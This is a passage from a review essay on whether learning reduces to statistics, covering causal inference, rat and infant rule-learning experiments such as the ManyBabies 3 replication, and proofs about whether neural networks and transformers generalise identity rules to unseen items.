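Pooling many noisy estimates is itself a statistical procedure, so Kearns may have defined queries too narrowly. A learner could also ask about groups of examples, such as how often two random examples have the same label. Blum and colleagues prove that this barely helps if the group size grows no faster than the logarithm of the string length. If a learner that asks about such groups can predict a family of rules even slightly better than chance, so can a learner that asks only about single examples. The limit is therefore fairly robust, but it applies only to learning from approximate averages.

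The broad reading still holds because it doesn't require learners to use averages. Solving equations is another way of extracting a regularity from data. In the three-bit case, a Bayesian learner that starts by giving equal probability to the eight possible rules would get the same answer. Learning that 100 has the label 1 eliminates four rules, learning that 010 has the label 0 eliminates two more, and learning that 001 has the label 1 leaves only the correct one. Each step applies Bayes' rule exactly, to a single example. With 100 bits, no computer could go through all the rules, but Gaussian elimination reaches the same conclusion without listing them.

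A defender of the broad reading can therefore accept the theorem, but has to count solving equations as statistical learning. Evidence that people and networks are good at tracking averages then supports only part of the claim.

### Observed contingencies don't determine causes

Suppose two lights, A and B, are each on half the time, and they match 90% of the time. When B is on, A is on with a probability of 0.9, and when B is off, A is on with a probability of 0.1. The contingency $\Delta P$ is therefore 0.8, and it is also 0.8 in the other direction. A might control B, B might control A, or a hidden switch might control both. In the last case, A might always follow the switch while B follows it 90% of the time. All three arrangements produce the same observations, with both lights on 45% of the time, both off 45% of the time, and each mismatch occurring 5% of the time.

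The difference appears when someone overrides the wiring and turns one of the lights on by hand:

| Arrangement | A is on when B happens to be on | A is on when someone turns B on | B is on when someone turns A on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A controls B | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| B controls A | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| A hidden switch controls both | 90% | 50% | 50% |

Someone who only watches the lights can't tell these arrangements apart, however long they watch. Any preference among them has to come from the prior, as it does with "always ABA" and "ABA today, ABB from tomorrow".

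If A always comes on before B, B presumably doesn't control A. Animals can also learn about order. Murphy, Mondragón and Murphy (2009), in *Covariation, Structure and Generalization*, describe rats that learned to expect food after two signals in one order but not in the reverse order. Each signal appeared in both positions in both rewarded and unrewarded pairs, so the rats couldn't succeed by learning about one signal alone. But order doesn't rule out a hidden switch that turns on both A and B, with A coming on sooner. A barometer falls before a storm because air pressure affects both, and as Blaisdell and Waldmann point out in *Rational Rats*, tampering with the barometer won't change the weather.

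The causal hierarchy theorem generalises the example. It uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between three levels of question: what is likely given what one observes, what would happen if one acted, and what would have happened if things had been different. Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard proved that, for almost every causal system, knowing all the answers at one level is not enough to answer every question at the next. "Almost every" means that the exceptions make up a vanishingly small share of the possible systems. A learner can still draw causal conclusions from observation if it also has assumptions, for example about which variables could affect which.

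So passively observed contingencies aren't enough for causal knowledge in general. But acting also produces contingencies, and a learner could find out whether B controls A by counting them. The learner could turn B on a hundred times and off a hundred times, in random order. If B controls A, then A will be on in about 90 of the cases with B on and about 10 of those with B off, so $\Delta P$ is again 0.8. If A controls B, or a hidden switch controls both, then A will be on about half the time whether B is on or off, and $\Delta P$ will be about zero.

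The count works only if the learner distinguishes turning B on from seeing it on. Suppose A controls B, and a learner sees B on 100 times and turns it on another 100 times. A will be on in about 90 of the first set and 50 of the second. A learner who pooled the two sets would conclude that A is on 70% of the time, which is wrong for both. An associationist can avoid this error by treating the learner's own action as another cue.

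Counting doesn't help a learner who has never acted on B. To predict what their first action will do, they have to infer what would happen if they intervened from what they have observed, which requires some idea of what causes what. Psychologists have tested whether rats can make this inference.

### Do rats distinguish seeing from doing?

In *Causal Reasoning in Rats*, Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006) taught rats that a light was sometimes followed by a tone and sometimes by sugar water. In the barometer example, the light corresponds to air pressure, the tone to the barometer and the sugar water to the storm. The rats also heard a noise at the same time as they got sugar water, which made the noise a direct signal of food. They received each pairing 24 times over six days.

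The experimenters then put a lever into the chamber for the first time. For some rats, pressing it produced the tone. Each of these rats had a partner in the next chamber that heard the tone at the same moments, whatever the partner did. The experimenters counted how often the rats put their noses into the feeder during the tone to measure how strongly they expected food. A rat that reasoned about causes should expect food when it merely heard the tone, because the light had probably come on unnoticed. If the rat had produced the tone by pressing the lever, the tone would not be evidence that the light had come on, so it would give the rat no reason to expect food. With the noise, it should make no difference whether the rat produced it.

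The results matched these predictions. According to the *Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats*, the experiment began with 32 rats, but the analysis covered 23, because five had failed to learn during training and equipment faults lost the data from four. Rats that produced the tone checked the feeder less than rats that only heard it (F(1, 21) = 5.12, p < 0.05), while rats that produced the noise checked the feeder about as often as rats that only heard the noise. The crucial test, whether pressing had a bigger effect with the tone than with the noise, gave a borderline result (p = 0.05).

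A second experiment, with 40 rats, compared this training with a causal chain, in which the tone came before the light and the light came before food. In a chain, a tone the rat produces should lead to food just as surely as one it only hears. Pressing the lever reduced feeder checks in the first group, as before, but had no reliable effect in the chain group. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the difference between the groups was statistically reliable only from ten to twenty seconds after the tone, when the chain group should have expected food but the other group should already have stopped expecting it. The chain rats also checked the feeder fairly little whether or not they had pressed, so pressing had less room to reduce their checks. A further experiment did show that the chain rats had learned something, since they checked the feeder more than rats that had received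 the tone and the light separately before the light was paired with food.

A simple association between tone and food can't explain why pressing matters. The two never occurred together during training, so the link must have gone through the light, and the tone should activate that link equally whether the rat produces the tone or only hears it. Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009) suggest in *"Causal reasoning" in rats* that pressing reduces feeder checks simply because a rat busy with the lever is less likely to have its nose in the feeder. When they repeated the experiment, the rats checked the feeder less in the conditions where they pressed the lever more. They also failed to reproduce the borderline result, finding that pressing reliably reduced checks with the noise but not with the tone.

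Blaisdell and Waldmann reply that the rats that pressed more within each condition did not check the feeder less, either in their own data or in those of Dwyer and colleagues. Dwyer and Burgess (2011), in *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour?*, answer that this is the wrong comparison, because some rats may be more active and do more of both. They are right that the comparison between conditions matters more. But competition between pressing and checking can't easily explain why pressing had no effect with the noise in the original experiment. The original group also reported further evidence in *The special status of actions in causal reasoning in rats* (2008).

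Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, reproduced the main effect with 20 rats and recorded their behaviour every tenth of a second. They argue that the details fit neither causal reasoning nor simple competition. To a hungry rat, a lever is something like prey, so a rat that has just grabbed it is most motivated to feed and tends to stay with it. Their experiment compared rats that produced the tone with rats that only heard it, but included no noise or causal chain for comparison, so it couldn't show whether the effect depends on what the rats had learned about causes.

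An associationist could also argue that the rats learned something new during the test, because they pressed the lever and no food followed. Suppose the tone starts the test with an associative strength of 0.5, the lever press starts at zero, and the learning rate in the Rescorla–Wagner rule is 0.3. When a rat hears the tone without food, the tone's strength falls to 0.35. When a rat produces the tone by pressing the lever, the tone also falls to 0.35, but the press falls to −0.15, so their combined strength is 0.20. After a single trial, the rat that pressed expects food less than its partner does, without any reasoning about causes. Bowers and Timberlake describe a published associative model that explains the effect in a similar way, with an inhibitory link between pressing and food.

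But the same arithmetic predicts that pressing would reduce the expectation of food after the noise, which didn't happen in the original experiment. Whether causal knowledge is needed to explain the rats' behaviour therefore depends largely on the difference between the tone and the noise. Another laboratory failed to find that difference, so the rat experiments are inconclusive for now.

Blaisdell and Waldmann cite numerous studies in which children and adults predicted different outcomes depending on whether they observed an event or produced it. This is good evidence that people represent more than the contingencies in the task. But they may have learned to do this from earlier contingencies, because even a young child has spent years pushing, pulling and switching things and seeing what happened next.

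## Whether infants, adults and animals extend a rule to new items

An adult who has heard "ga ti ga" and a few similar strings can tell that "wo fe wo" follows the same pattern, but adults have had decades to learn what kinds of pattern to look for. Babies have much less experience, so testing them is more informative. For more than 25 years, the best-known evidence that babies can extend such a pattern to new syllables has come from Marcus and colleagues, but in September 2026 a far larger study reported no sign that they do.

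### The 1999 experiments

Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of synthesised speech containing 16 different three-syllable strings, all ABA for some babies and all ABB for others. The babies then heard strings of new syllables, half of them in the familiar pattern. Like Saffran and colleagues, the researchers measured how long a baby kept its head turned towards a flashing light while a string played. In the first experiment, 15 of the 16 babies listened longer to the unfamiliar pattern, by about 40% on average.

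In that experiment, a baby could have recognised the order of voiced and unvoiced consonants without noticing that a syllable had come back. (The vocal cords vibrate for a voiced consonant such as "g" but not for an unvoiced one such as "t".) The consonants in the ABA strings tended to go from voiced to unvoiced and back, as in "ga ti ga", and those in "wo fe wo" do the same. In the second experiment, every consonant in the training strings was voiced, as in "le di le", and the two test pairs changed voicing in opposite directions, as in "ba po ba" and "ko ga ko".

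Babies might also have noticed only that ABB contains an immediate repetition and ABA doesn't, so the third experiment compared ABB with AAB, which both contain one.

| Experiment | Patterns | Babies who listened longer to the unfamiliar pattern | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABA and ABB | 15 of 16 | 1.13 |
| 2, with voicing controlled | ABA and ABB | 15 of 16 | 0.76 |
| 3, with a repetition in both patterns | AAB and ABB | 16 of 16 | 1.19 |

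The effect size is Hedges' *g*, the difference between the two average listening times divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. Values around 1 are very large for infant research.

If these results hold, the narrow reading is false of seven-month-olds. Marcus and colleagues concluded that babies have a tool for manipulating variables as well as one for tracking transitional probabilities. The experiments don't quite show this, because a baby could pass all three by noticing whether a string ends with the same syllable twice. The baby would have to recognize an immediate repetition even when the syllables are new, but would not have to compare the third syllable with the first.

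### Two decades of mixed results

Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams (2018), in *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, combined 20 reports from 11 laboratories, covering 63 experiments and 1,318 infants. The average effect size was 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.40), about a quarter of the average in the 1999 experiments.

The results also varied far more than chance would explain. Babies preferred the new pattern in some studies, as in 1999, and the familiar one in others. One team found that four-month-olds could learn a repetition pattern from musical tones but older babies couldn't. Another found that five-month-olds couldn't learn one from speech alone.

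Rabagliati and colleagues found larger effects for speech than for other stimuli, but also for anything likely to mean something to a baby, such as faces or pictures of dogs. Once they accounted for meaning, speech made no reliable further difference. This fits quite well with an earlier study by Marcus, Fernandes and Johnson (2007), in which infants learned patterns from syllables but not from tones or animal sounds. Infants who first heard the pattern in speech, however, could then recognise it in the other sounds. In another experiment, babies learned from tones after watching a video in which people seemed to use the tones to communicate.

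Age made no reliable difference in the meta-analysis, and ABA was no harder than patterns with an immediate repetition. But ABB produced larger effects than AAB, perhaps because babies remember the end of a string best.

Rabagliati and colleagues tested whether selective publication alone could explain the positive results. They examined the p-values of the 36 statistically significant results, which would be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 if no study had found a real effect. The values were bunched near zero, which suggests that at least some of the effects were real. But this test doesn't show how large the effects are, or how many failures went unpublished. Gerken, for example, mentioned only in a footnote that a pilot study with seven-month-olds had failed to reproduce the 1999 result.

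Small studies also tend to overestimate the effects they detect. With 16 babies, the average difference in listening time is statistically significant only if it exceeds about half the standard deviation of the individual babies' differences. If the true effect is half that size, a study this small can detect it only by overestimating it. A more reliable estimate needed many more babies and a commitment to publish the result whatever it was.

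### ManyBabies 3

ManyBabies is a collaboration in which many laboratories run the same infant experiment. Its third project, *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026), tested the ABA and ABB patterns in 30 laboratories. The researchers recruited 839 babies from 16 countries, mostly aged between five and twelve months, and analysed data from 650. A journal had accepted the plan before they collected any data, and they wrote the analysis with the conditions scrambled so that they couldn't see the results as they worked.

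The babies heard strings such as "fe ka fe" or "fe ka ka" for just under two minutes, then new strings such as "lo ni lo" and "lo ni ni". In simulations with only 400 babies, the researchers detected an effect of 0.1, less than half the meta-analysis's average, about 93% of the time.

The babies showed no detectable preference for either pattern. Averaged over the twelve test trials, they looked for 6.03 seconds during strings in the familiar pattern and 6.07 seconds during strings in the unfamiliar one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3% less time on the familiar pattern to about 2% more. In the first 1999 experiment, by contrast, babies listened 40% longer to the unfamiliar pattern.

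Visser and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 30 in favour of no effect, which means the data were about 30 times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one. This number depends on the prior, which is how likely each effect size is assumed to be if there is an effect. The analysis treated all sizes as equally likely, including implausibly large ones, and this pushes the Bayes factor towards no effect. The confidence interval is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the prior.

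The result didn't depend on the babies' age, whether they heard one language or several at home, which of the three methods was used to measure looking time, or whether they had trained on ABA or ABB. One laboratory accidentally played the training strings for four minutes instead of two, and its babies showed no effect either. Restricting the analysis to the first four test trials, in case the babies lost interest later, made no difference.

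The effect wasn't significantly different from zero in 30 of the 31 samples (one laboratory contributed two). The exception was a group of 15 babies in Italy. If there were no true effect, there would still be about an 80% chance that at least one of 31 samples would look significant. Most of the samples were too small to detect a modest effect, so each null result alone is weak evidence against one. But a sample of 16 would usually detect an effect as large as those of 1999, so if the effect were that large, many of the 31 samples should have shown it clearly.

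### Could the recordings explain the difference?

Visser and colleagues made new recordings because the originals contained sounds specific to English. They also found that the synthesiser had pronounced "le" and "li" almost identically, so "le li le" sounded much like one syllable repeated three times. In 11 of the 16 training strings from the second 1999 experiment, the A and B syllables shared a vowel, a consonant or both. The new strings avoided this overlap, which should have made the pattern easier to hear.

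Other changes could have made the task harder. The researchers recorded a man speaking the new syllables naturally, then gave them all the same pitch, length and loudness, whereas the original syllables varied. Visser and colleagues answer that other teams have found rule learning with equally controlled syllables. They add that a true rule about variables should apply to any two syllables a baby can tell apart, so the choice of recordings shouldn't matter much.

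This is a strong argument against a rule-learning ability that works automatically on any speech, but a weaker one against an ability that babies use only when something holds their attention. An adult who ignores a dull recording, for example, can still recognise an ABA pattern when paying attention.

Another replication, *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2022), used the original recordings and the same headturn procedure as in 1999 to test 96 seven-month-olds in four Dutch laboratories. The babies looked for 6.52 seconds at the familiar pattern and 6.60 seconds at the unfamiliar one. The Bayes factor was 3.08 in favour of no effect, which is only moderate evidence. Two laboratories had technical problems. One played the test strings in a fixed order, and the other lost the last three trials for ten babies. But no laboratory came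 close to the original effect.

Geambașu and colleagues suggest that English syllables may have been too unfamiliar to Dutch babies, who might have needed more than two minutes to get used to them. ManyBabies 3 found no effect in English-learning seven-month-olds tested with the headturn procedure, but there were only 19 of them and they heard the new recordings. Neither project played the original recordings to a large group of English-learning babies.

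The 1999 results are hard to attribute to chance. If each baby had been equally likely to prefer either pattern, the probability of at least 46 out of 48 preferring the unfamiliar one would be about four in a trillion. Such agreement would still be extremely unlikely if the true effect were 0.25. Something about the babies, the recordings or the procedure presumably produced it, but nobody has identified what. The babies may have shown a real ability that appears only under narrow conditions, or they may have responded to a cue unrelated to the rule. In either case, the 1999 results are no longer good evidence that seven-month-olds generally learn such rules from two minutes of speech.

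### What looking times cannot show

A baby who looks longer at one pattern must be able to tell the two apart, but equal looking times may only mean that the baby finds both equally interesting. The nine-month-olds in Gerken's experiments listened longer to the familiar pattern, while the babies in the 1999 study listened longer to the unfamiliar one. If half the babies in a study prefer the familiar pattern and half prefer the unfamiliar one, their preferences can average to zero even though every baby has learned the pattern.

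ManyBabies 3 makes some versions of this explanation unlikely. The effect didn't vary with age, as it would have if babies switched from preferring the familiar to preferring the new as they grew older. It also didn't vary between laboratories by more than chance, as it would have if the preference depended on how each laboratory ran the experiment. But opposite preferences among babies of the same age in the same laboratory would still cancel out.

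*Brief Report*, a study of whether rule learning is stable over time, retested 86 of the ManyBabies 3 infants six months later, when they were between 11 and 18 months old. It still found no evidence of rule learning.

Looking times can still be informative. In ManyBabies 3 they fell from about 7.5 seconds on the first test trial to about 5.1 on the last, as expected if the babies were getting used to the sounds. The first ManyBabies project used similar methods and confirmed that babies prefer the way adults talk to infants over the way adults talk to each other. Yet *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024) reports another null result, from a project with 37 laboratories and about 1,000 babies. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, conclude that infant methods have limitations that larger samples alone can't overcome.

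Two follow-up projects are using pupil size and brain activity, which may be more sensitive measures. Judit Gervain and colleagues found that newborns' brains respond differently to ABB strings than to ABC strings, in which all three syllables differ, but found no such difference between ABA and ABC strings. This suggests that the brain can detect an immediate repetition from birth, even among unfamiliar syllables. It doesn't suggest that newborns can relate syllables in any two positions, adjacent or not, as a rule over variables would allow.

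### Rules and statistics in adults

Adults can extend a repetition pattern to new syllables, as they did in experiments by Radulescu and colleagues. Recently, researchers have mostly asked whether adults learn rules by a process separate from statistical learning.

In *Statistical learning occurs during practice while high-order rule learning during rest period* (2021), Quentin, Fanuel and colleagues had volunteers press keys to match a target that appeared in one of four positions. The position followed a fixed cycle, such as 1, 2, 3, 4, on every other trial and was random on the trials in between. The position on one trial therefore helps to predict the position two trials later. Predicting the next position in the cycle is right on every cycle trial and on a quarter of random trials, or 62.5% of trials overall.

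The researchers measured statistical learning by comparing random trials where the target happened to match the prediction from two trials back with random trials where it didn't. People who had learned the overall frequencies would respond faster when it matched. To measure rule learning, the researchers compared cycle trials with the matching random trials. The prediction is correct on both, so only people who had also learned the alternation would respond faster on the cycle trials.

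Statistical learning grew while people practised and shrank during the short breaks between blocks, whereas rule learning did the opposite. This is weaker evidence for two processes than it seems, because rule learning appeared only in an experiment with 25 people who attended eight sessions, and not in a single-session experiment with 180. Its changes during practice and rest were also only just significant (p = 0.02 and p = 0.03).

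Someone could also learn this "rule" by using trials further back. If the target two trials ago matched the prediction from four trials ago, the next target has an 85% chance of matching its own prediction, compared with 25% if the earlier target didn't match. What Quentin and colleagues call a rule is therefore also a longer contingency between particular positions, and they never tested it on new positions. The same is true of the rule in *A neurophysiological perspective on the integration between incidental learning and cognitive control* (Takacs and Beste, 2023), which used a similar alternation in a task where people name the colour of a word. Whether the word and its colour conflicted changed the effect of statistical learning on response times, but not the effect of rule learning.

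In *Rational arbitration between statistics and rules in human sequence learning*, Maheu, Meyniel and Dehaene played 23 adults sequences of two sounds, A and B. Some sequences stayed random, some developed a bias (for example, towards repeating the last sound), and some settled into a repeating pattern such as AABB. As they listened, the volunteers moved a finger around a triangle whose corners stood for the three possibilities, so the researchers could follow the volunteers' beliefs from sound to sound.

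People correctly identified 90% of the repeating patterns and 72% of the biases. Their belief in a bias grew gradually, while their belief in a pattern jumped. *How do we detect the temporal structures of our environment?* describes this jump as something like an "aha" moment. A Bayesian learner should show the same difference. A pattern predicts the next sound with certainty, so each correct prediction doubles its odds against a random sequence, and ten in a row multiply them by 1,024. If a bias makes one outcome twice as likely as the other, ten sounds typically multiply its odds by only about 1.8.

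Simple transitional probabilities can't explain how people found the patterns. When AABB repeats, each sound is equally likely to be followed by itself or by the other, yet all 23 volunteers detected the pattern. A learner that remembers more than one previous sound could detect it, because B always follows AA. But Maheu and colleagues found that the confidence of purely statistical models with longer memories rose too gradually. The model that fitted best treated patterns and biases as separate sets of hypotheses and compared them by Bayes' rule.

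That is evidence for two kinds of hypothesis, which a single process of inference compares. It favours the broad reading over the narrow one, but less strongly than an experiment with new items would, because AABB is a pattern of two particular sounds and nobody asked the volunteers to recognise it in other sounds. The same goes for *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, which presents evidence that people compress such sequences with a small set of simple rules, much as Bayesian theories of learning predict.

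In *Statistical learning prioritizes abstract over item-specific representations*, Zhou and Tong (2025) examined what people keep in mind while they learn statistical patterns. In their first experiment, 97 students saw pictures, each followed by an invented character with two parts. One part indicated the picture's category, such as food, with varying reliability, and the other helped to identify the particular item, such as bread. The students then looked for the character they had just seen among several others. They were slightly slower when a distractor shared the target's category part than when it shared the other part, which suggests that the category part was more active in memory.

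The difference was only about 1%, and in a later test the students picked the right character just 28.5% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Still, the result goes against the idea that statistical learning stores only particular items and that abstraction needs another process. A category is easier to learn from statistics because it recurs across many items. But a category is a different kind of abstraction from the rule "third same as first", and the students didn't have to apply it to new pictures.

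### Animals

Animals have given clearer positive results than babies, though usually after far more training. Murphy, Mondragon and Murphy (2008), in *Rule Learning by Rats*, gave rats food after sequences in one pattern, such as ABA, but not after AAB or BAA. When the researchers built the same patterns from new tones, the rats still expected food after the rewarded pattern. But they may not have learned that the third tone was the same as the first. The pitch changes twice in ABA and only once in the other patterns, so a rat could succeed by noticing how many times it changed.

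Martin Giurfa and colleagues reported in 2001 that honeybees can learn to match. The bees saw a colour at the entrance to a maze and found sugar water by choosing the arm marked with the same colour. They then matched black-and-white patterns without further training, and bees trained on smells could match colours. Smells and colours share no visible features, so similarity between the old and new items can't explain the transfer from one to the other. Other bees learned to choose whichever option differed from the one at the entrance.

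Ducklings can apply a relation to new items without rewards and with almost no prior experience. In 2016, Antone Martinho and Alex Kacelnik let newly hatched ducklings follow a pair of moving objects that were either identical or different in shape or colour. The ducklings then chose between two pairs of new objects. About 68% of 113 ducklings preferred the pair with the relation they had first seen, whether that was "same" or "different".

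Neither result requires a rule stated over variables. A bee that has just seen blue may find it familiar when it sees it again, and could learn to follow familiarity, which works equally well for smells. A duckling may respond to how varied a pair looks. But in both cases the animal must respond to something other than the particular items, which is enough to refute the narrow reading.

Some researchers argue that people have a special sensitivity to abstract regularity. Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues reported in 2021 that people, including young children and adults with little schooling, spot the odd one out more easily among squares or rectangles than among irregular four-sided shapes. Baboons that had learned the task showed no such advantage. However, Andreas Nieder's laboratory reported in 2025 that two carrion crows did. Two birds are too few to show how common the ability is among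 crows, but the result makes it harder to argue that only humans have it. These experiments test which regularities an animal notices in a shape, so they bear only indirectly on whether it can extend a learned rule to new items.

### Is there a separate mechanism for rules?

The narrow reading is false for adults and probably for bees and ducklings. The null results in babies fit it but don't establish it, because a baby could recognise the pattern without looking longer at either string.

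A learner could also extend a rule without having a separate mechanism for rules. A brain that responds less strongly to a sound it has just heard already has a signal for "same as before", and this signal works even for unfamiliar sounds. Ordinary associative learning could then link the signal to food or to a position in a string of sounds. Rats and newborns may have no other means of extending a rule. That would explain why immediate repetition is easier for newborns than ABA, where another syllable separates the repeated ones.

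The ability to use many different relations between any positions, and to apply them immediately to new items, would be evidence for a separate mechanism. Adults can do this when someone states the rule, and often when they work it out themselves. But their ability could have come from language, schooling or years of practice with patterns. The adult experiments that separate rules from statistics don't settle the question, because their rules concern familiar items.

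It is also now unclear at what age the ability appears. By four or five, most children can apply grammar to invented words. In 1958, Jean Berko showed children a picture of a creature she called a wug, and most said that two of them were "wugs". This is weaker evidence than the ABA task was meant to provide, because "wug" rhymes with "bug" and "rug", whose plurals the children may already have known. The 1999 experiments were appealing because they seemed to rule out such similarities in babies too young to have learned much grammar. Several researchers responded by building neural networks that reproduced the babies' results, but most babies may not actually do what those networks were built to explain.

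## Whether neural networks trained on prediction acquire rules

Adults can extend a pattern to new items, whether or not babies can, so it still matters whether a neural network can learn to do the same. Marcus argued in the 1990s that networks with a separate input unit for every item can't. Mathematicians have since formalized and proved part of his argument, and other researchers have looked inside language models to find out how they complete ABA and ABB strings.

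### A theorem about unseen letters

Told that AA, GG, LL and MM are good words in an invented language and that AG, LM, GL and MA are bad ones, most people will say at once that YY is good and YZ is bad. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (Tupper and Shahriari, 2016) proved that a large class of learners must give YY and YZ the same rating. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper, 2020) extended the result to ordinary networks trained by gradient descent.

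The proof uses a relabelling $\tau$ that swaps Y and Z in the second place of a word and leaves everything else unchanged, so it turns YY into YZ. Let $L(D, w)$ be the rating a learner gives the word $w$ after training on the data $D$.

1. No training word has Y or Z in second place, so relabelling the training words changes nothing: $\tau(D) = D$.
2. By assumption, the learner's procedure is indifferent to the relabelling. If someone relabels both the training words and the test word, the rating stays the same: $L(\tau(D), \tau(w)) = L(D, w)$.
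3. With YY as the test word, it follows that

$$L(D, YZ) = L(\tau(D), \tau(YY)) = L(D, YY)$$

A network that starts from random weights will give somewhat different ratings after each training run. The theorem then implies that YY and YZ get the same rating on average. The argument also applies to the listening task. Swapping "wo" and "fe" in third place turns "wo fe wo" into "wo fe fe" but leaves all the training strings unchanged.

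The argument depends mainly on its second step, which requires that relabelling only the second letter make no difference to the learner. A learner that compares the two letters doesn't meet this condition, because the relabelling turns a match into a mismatch. Whether a network meets it depends on how the network encodes letters. If each letter has its own input unit in each place, the relabelling exchanges two units. Their starting weights come from the same random distribution and gradient descent adjusts them by the same formula, so the exchange makes no difference on average.

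The unit for a new item stays silent during training, as Marcus had emphasised, but this is only part of the explanation. The theorem also covers codes in which every letter activates every unit to some degree, as long as the codes are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying any two of them unit by unit and adding the results gives zero. If the codes are not orthogonal, the theorem no longer applies, because what the network learns about G or L can affect its response to Y.

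Brugiapaglia and colleagues tested this with networks of one to three intermediate layers. They trained each network on the 24 matched words from AA to XX and on 48 mismatched words, and repeated the experiment 40 times. With one unit per letter, or with random orthogonal codes, the networks showed no sign of telling YY from YZ. When each letter activated three of 26 units, so that codes could overlap, the networks rated YY higher than YZ on average, but well below AA. A learner that had the rule would rate YY and AA equally, so the higher rating for YY seems to reflect its resemblance to familiar words rather than knowledge of the rule.

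### The networks that answered Marcus

In 1999, Marcus and colleagues also tried their infant task on a simple recurrent network, which takes in one syllable at a time and keeps a trace of the earlier ones. The network failed on new syllables, but other researchers soon built networks that they said could succeed. Alhama and Zuidema (2019) examined each of these replies in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*.

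Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman first gave their network relevant experience by training it on 120 syllables to signal whether each syllable was the same as the last. They then trained it to output 0 for ABA and 1 for ABB. On strings of new syllables, its output was below 0.01 for both ABA strings, and 0.85 and 0.62 for the two ABB strings. This is good performance, but the babies heard only one pattern, and nobody told them which syllables matched. Marcus objected that the training signal itself followed a rule about sameness. Alhama and Zuidema reply, correctly, that an external signal doesn't put a symbolic rule into the network, though they also ask where a baby would get such a signal.

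Michiro Negishi changed the encoding to represent a syllable's vowel height and place of articulation as numbers on a continuous scale. The network then made larger errors on the unfamiliar pattern. Gerry Altmann and Zoltán Dienes gave the new syllables their own input and output units, froze some of the weights after training, and let the network keep learning during the test. Its predictions were closer to the correct syllable when the string followed the trained pattern. But Marcus pointed out that the most active output unit sometimes fit one pattern and sometimes the other.

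Some models included a part that detected repetition. Peter Dominey and Franck Ramus found that their ordinary network didn't reproduce the babies' behaviour, but a version that compared each syllable with the previous five did. A brain might plausibly do the task this way, but accepting that explanation means accepting much of what Marcus argued.

Alhama and Zuidema's main criticism is that most of these studies tested only whether a network responded differently to the two patterns, which it can do without being able to supply the missing syllable in "wo fe". They recommend testing both abilities. They also note that the networks went through the training strings many times, while the babies heard them for two minutes. Now that ManyBabies 3 has failed to find the difference in looking times, there is less reason to care whether a model reproduces it, and supplying the missing syllable is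 the more informative test.

Later networks at first did badly by that standard. Weyde and Kopparti (2018), in *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks*, used an alphabet of 12 letters, half for training and half for testing. Four common types of network learned the training strings perfectly but scored 50%, which is chance, at telling ABA from ABB with the new letters. The recurrent networks never predicted the right third letter, mostly because they predicted only letters from the training half. Weyde and Kopparti then trained the networks on all 12 letters but held back particular strings, such as "ded" when "ede" was in training. Even with familiar letters, accuracy at separating ABA from the other patterns was still 50%.

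Networks with built-in units for comparing letters solved the tasks perfectly, and Weyde and Kopparti concluded that the comparison has to be built in. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) gives a similar explanation for why standard networks fail Marcus's digit-copying task: people find it natural to copy every digit in the same way, and a standard network has no such preference. But an alphabet of 12 letters allows only 132 ABA strings. A network might need a comparison unit to learn the rule from so few strings, but not from a more varied set.

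Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, agree with Marcus about networks that have one unit per item or per property, but they gave each item a random list of numbers as its code instead. Their networks learned to judge whether two items were the same and to produce ABA sequences, including when tested on items that had not appeared in training. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, because 26 units allow at most 26 orthogonal codes, and random codes nearly always overlap. A network trained on enough random codes has in effect learned about the whole range of possible codes, including those of items it was not trained on.

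### Why transformers find it easier

Large language models are transformers, which contain components called attention heads. At each position in a text, a head multiplies a version of the current item's code by versions of the earlier items' codes. The larger the product, the more information the head passes on from the earlier item. Multiplying a code by itself tends to give a large product whatever the item, so attention heads can detect repetition even among unfamiliar items.

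Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, prove that a network's architecture affects whether it can generalize to symbols absent from its training data. In one of their tasks, a network predicts the output of short programs that set one variable to 1 and another to −1 and then print one of them. The test programs use variable names that did not appear in training. Fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, fail on new symbols however much training data they get. A transformer succeeds if it is wide enough and its training data are plentiful and varied enough.

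In the transformer that Boix-Adserà and colleagues analyse, training changes only the last layer, and all the attention weights keep their random starting values. The ability to register a match is therefore built into the architecture, and the network only has to learn that matches are relevant. Marcus could fairly count that built-in ability as support for his view. The theorem also covers only tasks where the answer is a label or a number. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that transformers with large codes can't learn to copy a symbol that was absent from training, because they have never learned to output it. Adding one adjustable number to each attention head corrects this. Another such addition, which makes it easier to compare codes directly, let transformers learn relational tasks from about a tenth of the data.

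### Rules against matched statistics

A network that does well on new examples of a rule may still rely on a statistical by-product of the rule. Kumar and colleagues devised a game to distinguish learning the rule from relying on its by-products. The player sees a grid of 49 covered tiles with one red tile showing, and tries to uncover the other red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. In some versions, the red tiles followed a rule, such as forming a rectangle, a symmetrical pattern, or a shape and its copy.

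For each of eight rules, Kumar and colleagues also made boards that had similar statistics but were not generated by a rule. To make these boards, they trained a network to guess a hidden tile from the other 48. Then they started from a random board and used the network's guesses to recolour the tiles one at a time, going over the whole board 20 times. The resulting boards, called metamers, usually matched the originals in the number of red tiles and in how often neighbouring pairs and triples had the same colour, except on some of these statistics for pyramids and symmetrical patterns.

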